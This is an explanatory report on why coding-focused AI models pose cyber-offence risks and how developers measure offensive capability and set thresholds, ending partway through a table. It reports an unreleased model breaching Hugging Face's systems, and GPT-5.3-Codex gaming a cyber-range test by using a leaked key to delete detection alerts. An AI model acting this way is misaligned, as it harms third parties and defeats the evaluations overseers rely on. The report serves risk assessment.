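# Cyber-offence as the main misuse risk of coding-focused AI models, and how developers decide which misuse scenarios matter most

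## What are coding-focused models, and what counts as cyber-offence?

A coding-focused model is an AI model that its developer trains or sells mainly for writing, repairing and maintaining software. Such a model usually works as an agent, meaning it can edit files and run commands on a computer as well as answer in text. Cyber-offence means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, disrupting them or taking data from them. The two are connected because intruders exploit the same flaws that programmers repair. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has published a safety policy that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

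### A coding agent at work

If customers of a small web shop complain that they can see other people's invoices, the shop's programmer might pass the complaint to a coding agent. The agent reads the repository, which holds the program's files and their change history, and searches it for the code that displays invoices. That code looks up an invoice by its number without checking whether the visitor placed the order. The agent adds the check and runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that confirm that each feature still works. One test fails because the new check also stops the shop's staff from opening invoices. The agent reads the error message, changes the check to admit staff, and runs the tests again. Once they pass, the programmer reviews the change.

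A chat model could have proposed the same check, but the programmer would then have had to paste it into the right file, run the tests and copy the error message back into the chat. An agent reads, edits, runs and corrects the code by itself, as often as the task requires, and each error message gives it new evidence about how the code behaves on that particular system.

Coding-focused models differ from general chat models more in their training and tools than in the underlying technology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one such model, describes it as combining an earlier coding model's programming ability with a general model's reasoning and professional knowledge. OpenAI nevertheless does not intend it for conversation. The company ran its usual conversational tests for prohibited content but cautioned that they do not reflect real-world risk for a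 coding-focused model. The worry with a chat model is mostly what its text contains, whereas a coding agent can also use a file system, a command line and a package manager (a tool that fetches other people's code), so even an innocent instruction like "clean the folder" can lead to lost data.

Developers therefore confine the agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits what its commands can reach. In the cloud, OpenAI's agent runs in its own isolated container with no network access by default. On a user's own machine, the default sandbox also blocks the network and restricts edits to the current project. Users can relax these limits and often have reason to, because an agent may need to download a missing component before it can run anything. OpenAI launched the cloud version with no internet access, but after users asked for it, the company let them choose which sites the agent could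 reach for each project. These defaults protect a user from the agent's mistakes and from hostile text the agent might read online. They offer much less protection against a user who means harm, since that user controls many of the settings.

### The vocabulary of an attack

The missing check in the web shop is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner meant to prevent. An *exploit* is a working method of using the flaw, here to read strangers' invoices. The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the people who maintain the software don't know about it, because they have had zero days to repair it. Thieves can also use known flaws, because many owners install repairs late, but a zero-day is worth more because no repair exists.

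To rob an online shop, a thief has to learn what software it runs, find a flaw, build an exploit, collect the data without raising an alarm and then turn the stolen names and addresses into money. The exploit is only one stage in this sequence, which is called the *attack chain*, or kill chain. A stage that holds attackers back because it needs scarce skill, time or money is a *bottleneck*. The bottleneck depends on the attacker. An experienced attacker may find flaws easily but struggle to sell the data, while a beginner may never get past the first stage.

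*Uplift* is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with the model, compared with the tools already available. Help with a stage that the attacker could manage anyway saves a little time, but the same amount of help at a bottleneck may make possible an attack that he could not otherwise have carried out. The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, concentrates on outcomes that nobody could achieve without frontier AI, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research or tools, so its baseline rises whenever public tools improve, and a model that provides a lot of uplift one year may provide little the next. Developers also have no agreed threshold for how much uplift matters. Several firms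 write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these ambiguous terms leave developers to use their own judgement.

A *threat model* combines these elements into a structured account of who might attack, what steps they would take, what harm would result, and where AI would help. A *misuse scenario* is one specific combination within that model. In the web shop example, a lone thief with little training might use a coding agent to find the invoice flaw, copy the customer list and send the customers false payment demands. Replacing the thief with a criminal group, or the shop with a hospital, would create a different scenario with different bottlenecks and harm.

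Misuse is harder to manage because offensive work mostly looks the same as defensive work. The owner of an online shop could reasonably ask a model to "find every page in this shop that shows customer data without checking who is asking", but a thief could make the same request, and the correct answer would be identical. Requests like this, which can serve either purpose, are called *dual-use*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, acknowledges that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities can also enable malicious actors. Security firms even attack their clients' systems, with permission, to learn what a real intruder could do. The client's permission separates such a attack, called a penetration test, from cyber-offence, but the code a model reads usually contains no record of that permission.

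Misuse also differs from a model causing harm on its own. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model under test breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The damage from such a breach can resemble a criminal's work, and the skill involved is the same, but no malicious user directed it. Some company policies therefore treat deliberate misuse and unintended hazards separately. Misuse concerns how much a model helps people who intend to do harm.

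### Three meanings of "risk"

Discussions of AI and cyber-attacks often use the word "risk" for three different things.

*Capability* is what a model can do under test conditions, such as whether it can find the invoice flaw and build a working exploit. *Likelihood* is the chance that someone will misuse the model in that way and succeed. It depends on how many thieves there are, what they want, whether they can access the model, what safeguards they face and whether easier methods exist. *Severity* is how bad the result would be. A leaked list of invoices is a nuisance for a few hundred people, but the same type of flaw in a hospital's records could do lasting damage.

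The three do not always go together. A highly capable model may rarely be misused because its developer admits only a few customers, and a weak model may contribute to a great deal of petty crime. Even developers do not always keep the terms separate. In the GPT-5.3-Codex document, OpenAI says in one place that it treats the model as "High capability" in biology and in another as "High risk", with the same safeguards in mind.

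OpenAI's framework uses severity, capability and likelihood at different stages. Severity helps determine which dangers the company tracks. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, and it tracks a danger only if there is a plausible path to harm on that scale. The danger must also be measurable, new in the sense described above, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Capability determines when stronger protection becomes necessary. The company considers likelihood when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough, by asking how probable severe harm would be with them in place.

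By this standard, robbing one web shop falls far short of severe harm, though OpenAI says its wider safety measures also address lesser harms. A million such robberies might meet the standard. The Frontier Model Forum lists among its open questions how to treat uplift that accumulates across many novice attackers, as opposed to uplift that lets a single attacker do great damage.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

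A safety framework is a company's published protocol for testing its models for severe dangers and deciding how to respond to the results. The first appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve. Their three most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyber-offence and the automation of AI research. Companies adopted the early frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

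Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or measures that stop malicious users from exploiting its dangerous skills. A company could instead base its thresholds on the likelihood or severity of harm, which is closer to what people care about. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers prefer capability thresholds because estimates of future harm are too uncertain to apply reliably, whereas a developer can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. The drawback is that a crossed threshold shows what a model could contribute to an attack, but not how probable the attack is.

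OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches *High* if it removes existing bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The main concern is volume. In the web shop example, a High model would let one thief attack thousands of moderately protected shops instead of a handful.

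The *Critical* level involves harder targets and newer methods. A model reaches it if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general aim. The risk OpenAI describes at this level is that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems.

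The two levels also trigger different duties. At High, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company. Large-scale use by its own staff requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The High threshold for biology does not carry this requirement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, says this is probably what the text means. The framework's reason for the difference is that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other danger. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place while the model is still in development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and it commits to halting development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

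A developer can act without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, though it said it lacked definitive evidence. It took the same approach to the Critical level in August with a model called Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then tightened its security and paused only the Astra activities that did not meet the new controls. It is hard to judge from outside whether this satisfies OpenAI's promise to halt until a Critical standard exists, because the framework's text does not contain that standard.

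On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But no published replacement for the framework had been found by 4 December 2026, and the old levels remained in use. On 5 November, OpenAI rated a new security model Critical, where its predecessor had been High, as Mehraj reported for Reuters in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The definitions of April 2025 therefore still apply.

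Two questions remain. The first is why cyber-offence should stand out as a risk of models built for code, since the framework lists cybersecurity beside biology and AI self-improvement without ranking the three. The second is how developers choose which scenarios get the most protection. Attackers range from teenagers to intelligence services and targets from web shops to power grids, and no company can guard against every combination with equal care.

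## Why does skill at writing software carry over to attacking it?

Programmers and intruders look for the same flaws, and to find them both have to learn how someone else's program behaves and spot the case its author did not foresee. An AI model does both jobs with the same tools, sometimes inside the same product, and this overlap is the main reason cyber-offence comes up whenever a developer assesses a coding-focused model. Published scores give little support to the separate idea that a model specialised in code is more dangerous than a general model of the same generation.

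### The work that both jobs share

The agent in the web shop began by reading an unfamiliar repository and finding the code that displayed invoices. A search for vulnerabilities begins the same way. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic staff hunted for zero-days with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company announced in April 2026 and at first released only to selected partners. The staff had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defined constants might get a 1, while one that processed raw data from the internet or handled logins might get a 5. An experienced programmer could produce much the same ratings, because they depend on knowing what each part of a program is for.

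Some of the flaws took very close reading to find. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, contained a mistake that dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. The program used one number to mark parts of a picture that belonged to no section. A separate counter numbered the sections, and nothing stopped it from reaching that same number. If it did, the program would treat a part that belonged to no section as if it belonged to one, and write data where it should not. Ordinary videos have far fewer sections than that. Researchers had also run FFmpeg on millions of randomly generated videos, a technique known as fuzzing, without triggering the problem. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn this flaw into a working exploit. But finding it required noticing that two pieces of code made incompatible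 assumptions, and a programmer needs the same understanding to change either piece safely.

Reading code can suggest a vulnerability, but the suspicion then has to be tested. Anthropic's researchers put the program and its source code in an isolated container, started Claude Code, the company's ordinary coding agent, and gave it a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, formed a hypothesis, ran the program to check it, added debugging code where that helped, and repeated these steps. It then either reported that it had found nothing or produced a bug report and a demonstration exploit. The agent would have followed the same procedure if asked to find out why a shop's staff could no longer open invoices.

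A case from late 2025 shows how much this loop can matter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reports that a security engineer, Andrew MacPherson, was using an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to study a known vulnerability in React, a widely used library for building web pages. He first asked the model to examine the repair and work out what flaw it fixed, then tried sending many more prompts, but neither approach worked. He then guided the agent through setting up a local test environment and feeding the software malformed input, and within a week the work had led to previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is one anecdote from a vendor, and an expert was steering throughout, so it is weak evidence about what the model could do alone. But the model made progress only after it could test its guesses against a running program.

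To run programs, an agent has to be fluent with command-line tools. Developers measure this with tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model compiles code, trains other models and sets up servers. They measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In OpenAI's version, the model gets a Linux machine with common offensive tools installed and issues commands much as a person would. It works the way a programmer does, though with different tools. An agent that can install a missing component, interpret an error log and restart a stalled service already knows a good deal about operating someone else's machine.

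Both jobs can also take hundreds of steps. OpenAI's recent coding models use compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep working past the limit on how much text it can handle at once. OpenAI advertises compaction for large code changes and, in its safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex, credits it with sustained progress on capture-the-flag challenges. The document also describes vulnerability discovery as running many commands and moving between tools over long stretches.

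Weaknesses in coding also carry over to attacking. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* is a review by Irregular, a security laboratory that tests AI models, with data up to November 2025. It found that models still failed to keep to a plan over thousands of interactions, lost track of a network's layout or what they had already tried, and kept pursuing dead ends. Any of these failings would also ruin a long software project. A developer that fixes them to sell a better coding agent therefore removes some of the limits on attackers, whether or not it considers security.

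### Success that a machine can check

Developers improve coding models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. This requires a way to score a large number of attempts quickly and reliably. Software tasks allow this because a program can run the tests and count how many pass. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5.3-Codex in behaviour as specific as leaving a user's own edits alone. A simulated user made conflicting changes while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it did not undo them.

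Exploits can be checked in the same way, since an exploit either gives access or does not. Many serious flaws involve a program using memory it shouldn't, which Address Sanitizer, a standard programmers' tool, detects automatically. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and every one proved real. Programs can also check the harder step of turning a flaw into an exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley that divides exploit-writing into 16 capabilities and checks each one by program, with no human or AI judge. At the upper levels, the exploit has to answer a challenge from the target software and keep working when the layout of memory changes, so a memorised answer won't pass.

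ExploitBench is a test, but any check that can grade an attempt can also supply a reward during training. Developers could therefore choose to train models to write exploits in much the same way as they train them to code, using a kind of check that doesn't exist for essays or business plans.

Automatic checks have gaps, however. ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, adds an AI judge to confirm that the model used the intended vulnerability and not an easier one. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but reached only 157 of them through the intended flaw. This difference matters for grading the model, but would matter little to a criminal. The larger gap is in the rest of the attack chain, where no program can readily grade whether a victim was worth robbing, whether an intruder would have stayed unnoticed for a month, or whether the stolen data would have found a buyer.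 The argument from reinforcement learning is therefore strong for finding and exploiting flaws but much weaker for running a criminal operation.

Finally, an exploit is itself software. Once a model has written a working one, its user, unlike the maker of a biological weapon, needs no laboratory or materials. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an outsider run code on a machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. These figures don't cover the other stages of an attack, and the engineers had a company's computing resources.

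A repair is software too, so defenders gain from the same speed, but a repair takes more steps than an attack. Maintainers must confirm the flaw, accept the change and publish it, and then the owners must install it. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities they had reported finding. Part of the delay came from a precaution that attackers have no reason to take. To avoid overwhelming maintainers, Anthropic had professional reviewers check the most serious reports before anyone sent them on.

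### A by-product of coding, or a target of training?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software, and that these capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Coding is only one of the three causes they name. They add that the same improvements made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. This is the company's own account, and "not explicitly" leaves open the possibility that the model learned from vulnerabilities in its training data. Public code repositories contain many security fixes, each with the faulty version still in the change history, so a model trained on ordinary code will have seen many vulnerabilities even if nobody selected them.

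OpenAI's record is mixed evidence that coding skill carries over to attacking software. In December 2025, the company reported that scores on one of its main cybersecurity tests had jumped with each of three models, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. It explained such jumps as general improvements that also show up in specialised fields. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the new model as the first that the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If it was the first, the three earlier jumps happened without such training.

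It is surprisingly hard to tell from the results what the direct training achieved. On CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, OpenAI reports 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for its predecessor, and calls the two comparable. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the safety document reports no material change in peak performance, while the launch announcement shows a rise from 67.4% to 77.6%. The safety document counts a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, which hides gains in consistency. The announcement does not specify its method, but the two results would be compatible if it counted single attempts. The clearest advance came in multi-step attacks on simulated networks, which test planning and the ability to sustain a long task at least as much as the ability to identify flaws. Some of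 these tests may also have left too little room for improvement to show an effect of the training.

Anthropic tried to hold down Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skill while its other abilities grew. ITPro quotes the company as saying "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. The Decoder reported a big leap in the model's coding, while the commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, described its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. This suggests that a developer can at least partly separate coding skill from cyber skill. But without a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way for comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much the intervention contributed.

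Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that wasn't specifically trained for cyber tasks, and attributes any skill it has at them to general gains. It still outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's cyber evaluations, but fell short of the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. The gap was much wider in exploiting vulnerabilities than in finding them. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in a test on open-source projects, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but it produced only 4 working exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

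Finding flaws thus seems to come almost automatically with coding ability, but exploiting them does not. This is what the mechanism would predict, since finding a flaw is debugging, which every coding model learns to do. Turning a flaw into control over a machine is a separate skill that programmers rarely need, and it often requires defeating protections designed to make flaws harmless. Opus 4.6 showed the same gap earlier. It was good at identifying and repairing vulnerabilities, but it turned the flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

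It is less clear why exploitation lags. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic attributes the gap in Opus 5 to a deliberate choice not to train it on offensive tasks. But Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview became far better at writing exploits than its predecessors without explicit training. Missing training therefore can't fully explain the gap in Opus 5 unless Mythos 5 received training that Mythos Preview did not. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* attributes the gap only "in part" to the omitted training. The scale of the Mythos models is another obvious possible explanation.

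Irregular, which does not develop these models, also does not name a single cause. On its hardest private tasks, which involve chaining several vulnerabilities or taking apart undocumented protocols, the best models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, better-curated training data and better scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. Better reasoning is a general ability, and the curated data may well include deliberate training, so the by-product account and the training account are probably both partly right. Judging by the evidence from Anthropic's models, general ability does more than deliberate training to explain skill at finding flaws. Deliberate training could play a larger part in skill at writing exploits.

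### Do coding-focused models attack better than general ones?

Evidence from the AI developer xAI suggests that practice at coding is not the decisive factor in a model's skill at attacking software. xAI trained Grok Code Fast 1 on a coding-focused mixture of data and then on demonstrations of coding tasks and tool use. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model was weaker than the company's general model, Grok 4, in every category of dual-use capability measured. With safeguards removed and tools available, it solved 22.5% of the challenges in CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and answered 62.1% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. xAI concluded that the model did not meaningfully change the risk landscape.

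Grok Code Fast 1's lower hacking scores than Grok 4's are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that coding skill carries over to attacking software. xAI built Grok Code Fast 1 to be fast and efficient, and it also trailed Grok 4 in biology and chemistry, as one would expect of a generally less capable model, whatever its speciality. The results date from August 2025, before much of the rise that Irregular measured. They do show that the label "coding model" is a poor guide to danger, because a specialised model can be cheaper and weaker than the same company's general model.

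OpenAI's models allow a closer comparison, because GPT-5.2-Codex is a version of the general model GPT-5.2 further optimised for agentic coding. The first three rows of the table give scores from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.3-Codex. The other rows give success rates from OpenAI's safety document on Irregular's private challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
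|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real code) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Irregular: network attack simulation | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evasion of detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The general model scored best or tied for best throughout Irregular's challenges, including 100% on network attacks, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%. However, the test conditions differed. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own command-line product with web search on, and restarted the agent when it gave up early or asked for hints. For the comparison runs, Irregular used its own harness, the program that passes commands and results between a model and its tools. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording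 whether both older models ran in this harness or only the general one. A harness can change a score considerably, so the 14-point gap combines differences between the models with differences between their set-ups. Irregular also used only a subset of its challenges, and OpenAI does not say how many.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are the more instructive pair because the second is derived from the first. Extra training in agentic coding raised the Codex version's score by less than two points on each coding test and not at all on capture-the-flag. It passed one more scenario than the general model on OpenAI's simulated networks but did much worse on Irregular's. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.2-Codex as its strongest model yet for cybersecurity, but the general model did as well on capture-the-flag, so most of that strength probably came from GPT-5.2 rather than the specialisation. The small differences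 on the coding tests suggest this is because a leading general model already codes nearly as well as its specialised version, which leaves little extra coding skill to carry over.

The table also offers weak evidence about which parts of coding skill matter. From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, the code-repair score hardly changed, while the command-line score rose 13 points and the capture-the-flag score rose 10. That would make sense if skill at operating a computer were scarcer than skill at writing a correct patch. But three models from one company are too few to establish a correlation, and the last was trained directly on vulnerabilities, which alone could have raised its capture-the-flag score. Evasion scores stayed within a point of one another, so whatever improved these models at the command line did not noticeably help them hide from monitoring, which programmers rarely need to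 do.

Developers can also work in the other direction and turn a coding model into a security model. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes a small model, released in July 2026 to approved customers only, that the company made by giving its coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash further training in cybersecurity. The training used executable security environments, where the model works with running software, rather than only fixed sets of examples. Microsoft wanted a cheap tool for finding and patching vulnerabilities and started from a coding model, as one would expect if that model already had most of the necessary skill. When the company used the new model in place of 80% of the existing models in MDASH, its system for scanning code with several models at once, the score on a large test of vulnerability analysis rose from 88.4% to 95.95%.

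On its own, the same model scored 0.314 on CVE-Bench and zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test on which Mythos Preview had succeeded 157 times. Added security training therefore did not automatically make a coding model a capable attacker, but the zeros are hard to interpret because the model may have been unable to write the exploits or may have declined to. The model is small, and Microsoft trained it for defensive tasks such as patching, not for offensive ones such as deploying malware. The tested version also included safety training that makes it cautious about ambiguous requests.

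Coding ability is a large part of what makes a model useful for cyber-offence, but specialising in coding adds little that a strong general model lacks. The most capable attacker in these comparisons, Mythos Preview, is a general-purpose model. A coding product does provide tools and permissions that an intruder would otherwise have to set up, but Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview the same ones by running it in Claude Code. A developer that applied its cyber safeguards only to models labelled as coding models would leave capable general-purpose models without them.

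## How is offensive capability measured, and how far has it come?

Developers and government testers measure offensive capability by giving a model attack tasks in a closed environment and counting how many it completes. By that measure, progress has been fast. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, although the model failed three of fifteen scenarios on small simulated networks. In December, two newer OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Such scores are harder to interpret for real attacks, mainly because the tests leave out human defenders.

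### Three skills and three tests

To choose its tests, OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm by either of the routes in its definition of High, and found that each had required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced exploits that worked in real operations, carry an attack through from start to finish, and operate consistently enough to multiply the damage or avoid detection. If severe harm requires all three, a model that lacks one should fall short of High, and testing each skill separately can reveal which one is missing.

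This reasoning is weakest where it generalizes from past attackers to future ones. OpenAI does not name the incidents, and people presumably did most of the work in them. A person who fails nine times out of ten wastes months, whereas a model can just try again. Consistency may therefore matter less to an attacker who has a model, at least when a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

OpenAI tests whether the model can find and use exploits by giving it professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. An in-house expert sorts public challenges by the knowledge they require, and OpenAI keeps those that need at least two linked steps of exploitation and can't be solved by copying a textbook example. The tasks include breaking into web applications, reverse-engineering programs and defeating faulty encryption. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on these challenges. OpenAI acknowledges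 that they test isolated skills along a preset path. The solver knows that a flaw exists and only has to reach it. An attacker inside a real company's network would first have to work out which machines were worth targeting, and might also need false identities, phishing messages and a way to respond to the defenders.

OpenAI uses CVE-Bench, which contains real flaws in web applications, to test how consistently its models perform. The model gets a general description of the task but no description of the flaw. OpenAI's security experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, so the test shows how often a model fails at tasks it should be able to do. Each model gets three attempts at each challenge, and OpenAI reports the average success rate of a single attempt rather than the best result. Technical problems limited the test to 34 of the 40 challenges, or 102 attempts per model,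 so GPT-5.3-Codex's lead of 90% to 87% over GPT-5.2-Codex amounts to about three attempts. OpenAI warns that flaws in web applications matter less to serious operations than flaws in operating systems.

To test whole operations, OpenAI uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must plan how to reach an abstract goal, exploit the kinds of weaknesses real intruders encounter, and link the steps together. OpenAI introduced its range in April 2025 and has added scenarios since. GPT-5.3-Codex passed twelve of the fifteen scenarios (80%), compared with eight (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex and nine (60%) for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Four of the fifteen were new. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of these and both older models failed all four, so the new scenarios account for half of its four-scenario lead over GPT-5.2-Codex.

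Some of the new passes were still impressive. In one scenario, the model had to detect that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, reverse-engineer it and use the results to break into the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses the exploit required, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. Another scenario required the model to control a remote machine over an unreliable connection, which is simple in principle but takes a lot of trial and error.

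GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios: the one that most directly tested evasion of a detection system, one that required forging a trusted certificate, and one called Leaked Token. The older GPT-5.2-Codex had passed Leaked Token, according to OpenAI's results table. (OpenAI's text credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with that pass, but only the table fits the published pass rates.) OpenAI had found an unintended weakness in Leaked Token during the GPT-5.2-Codex release and then fixed it, which may explain why the newer model failed.

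The range is more realistic than a capture-the-flag challenge but much easier than a well-run company network. OpenAI points out that its scenarios lack the defences and monitoring that might interrupt an intruder. They also lack the clutter of a network that people have used for years, so the best route is easier to spot.

Models sometimes succeed in ways the testers did not intend. In the detection scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex at first set off so many alerts that the range blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in an exposed log, used the key to delete the alerts, and took the flag. OpenAI closed this loophole, and the model kept trying similar tricks without success. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

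### What one success in sixteen shows

OpenAI gives a model sixteen trials at each range scenario and records a pass if at least one succeeds. If the trials are independent and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance of a pass is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials therefore has about a 56% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 81% for a model that succeeds in 10% of trials and 97% for one that succeeds in 20%.

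A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt on every scenario would therefore pass about twelve of the fifteen on average, which is what GPT-5.3-Codex scored. Its real success rates were probably much higher on the seven scenarios that all four compared models passed, but the published score does not distinguish a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails.

This weakens the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex was more consistent than earlier models. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High because it lacked the necessary operational consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test meant to measure consistency, the two models were about three attempts apart, and the range's scoring rule doesn't show consistency at all. OpenAI also read the records of the runs, and describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had seen that could reliably handle the unstable connection. That may well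 be right, but outsiders can't check it without success rates for individual trials, and consistency has the least published evidence of the three skills.

How much an agent's reliability matters depends on the attacker. A thief who sends an agent against a thousand web shops can tolerate failure at nine hundred of them. A spy who wants one ministry's files may get only one attempt, because a failure can alert the defenders. A pass on the range therefore helps predict the thief's success but is weak evidence of the spy's. Generous scoring is still useful in a safety test because it makes developers less likely to overlook a dangerous ability that appears only occasionally.

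### The "cannot rule out" rule

OpenAI calls the pass marks on these tests "canary thresholds" because they are meant to give early warning. It considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. Earlier models had missed at least one of the marks, and OpenAI's leadership and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed those results with other evidence and decided that the models were below High. GPT-5.3-Codex met all three. OpenAI could therefore no longer use the tests to show that the model was below High, but the results did not prove that it had reached High either, which is why OpenAI said that it could not rule High out.

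In another outside evaluation by Irregular, however, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench. This benchmark tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation under realistic constraints, which requires choosing between branching paths, respecting limits and recovering when the network is not in the expected state. Automating whole operations is one of the two ways to reach the High threshold, so this result was the best published evidence that the model had not reached it.

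The zero on CyScenarioBench did not rule out a High rating, however. A model can also qualify as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws, which CyScenarioBench does not mainly measure. A poor test set-up can also produce a zero. And a developer that waited until a model passed every difficult test might learn only after release that the model had crossed the threshold.

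Later scores suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex's zero reflected a weakness in the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on CyScenarioBench of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. If the challenges stayed the same, more capable models could solve some of them, and GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the skill. OpenAI's February classification was therefore probably a few months ahead of the model's actual ability to run whole operations, which seems a reasonable error given how quickly the scores rose.

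The rule makes the label less informative, because "High" can describe a model that OpenAI could not show to be below the threshold as well as one far above it. The problem grows as models become too capable for the tests, because a test that every new model passes can no longer show that any of them is below the threshold.

### From High to Critical in seven months

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position on cybersecurity |
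|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Below High |
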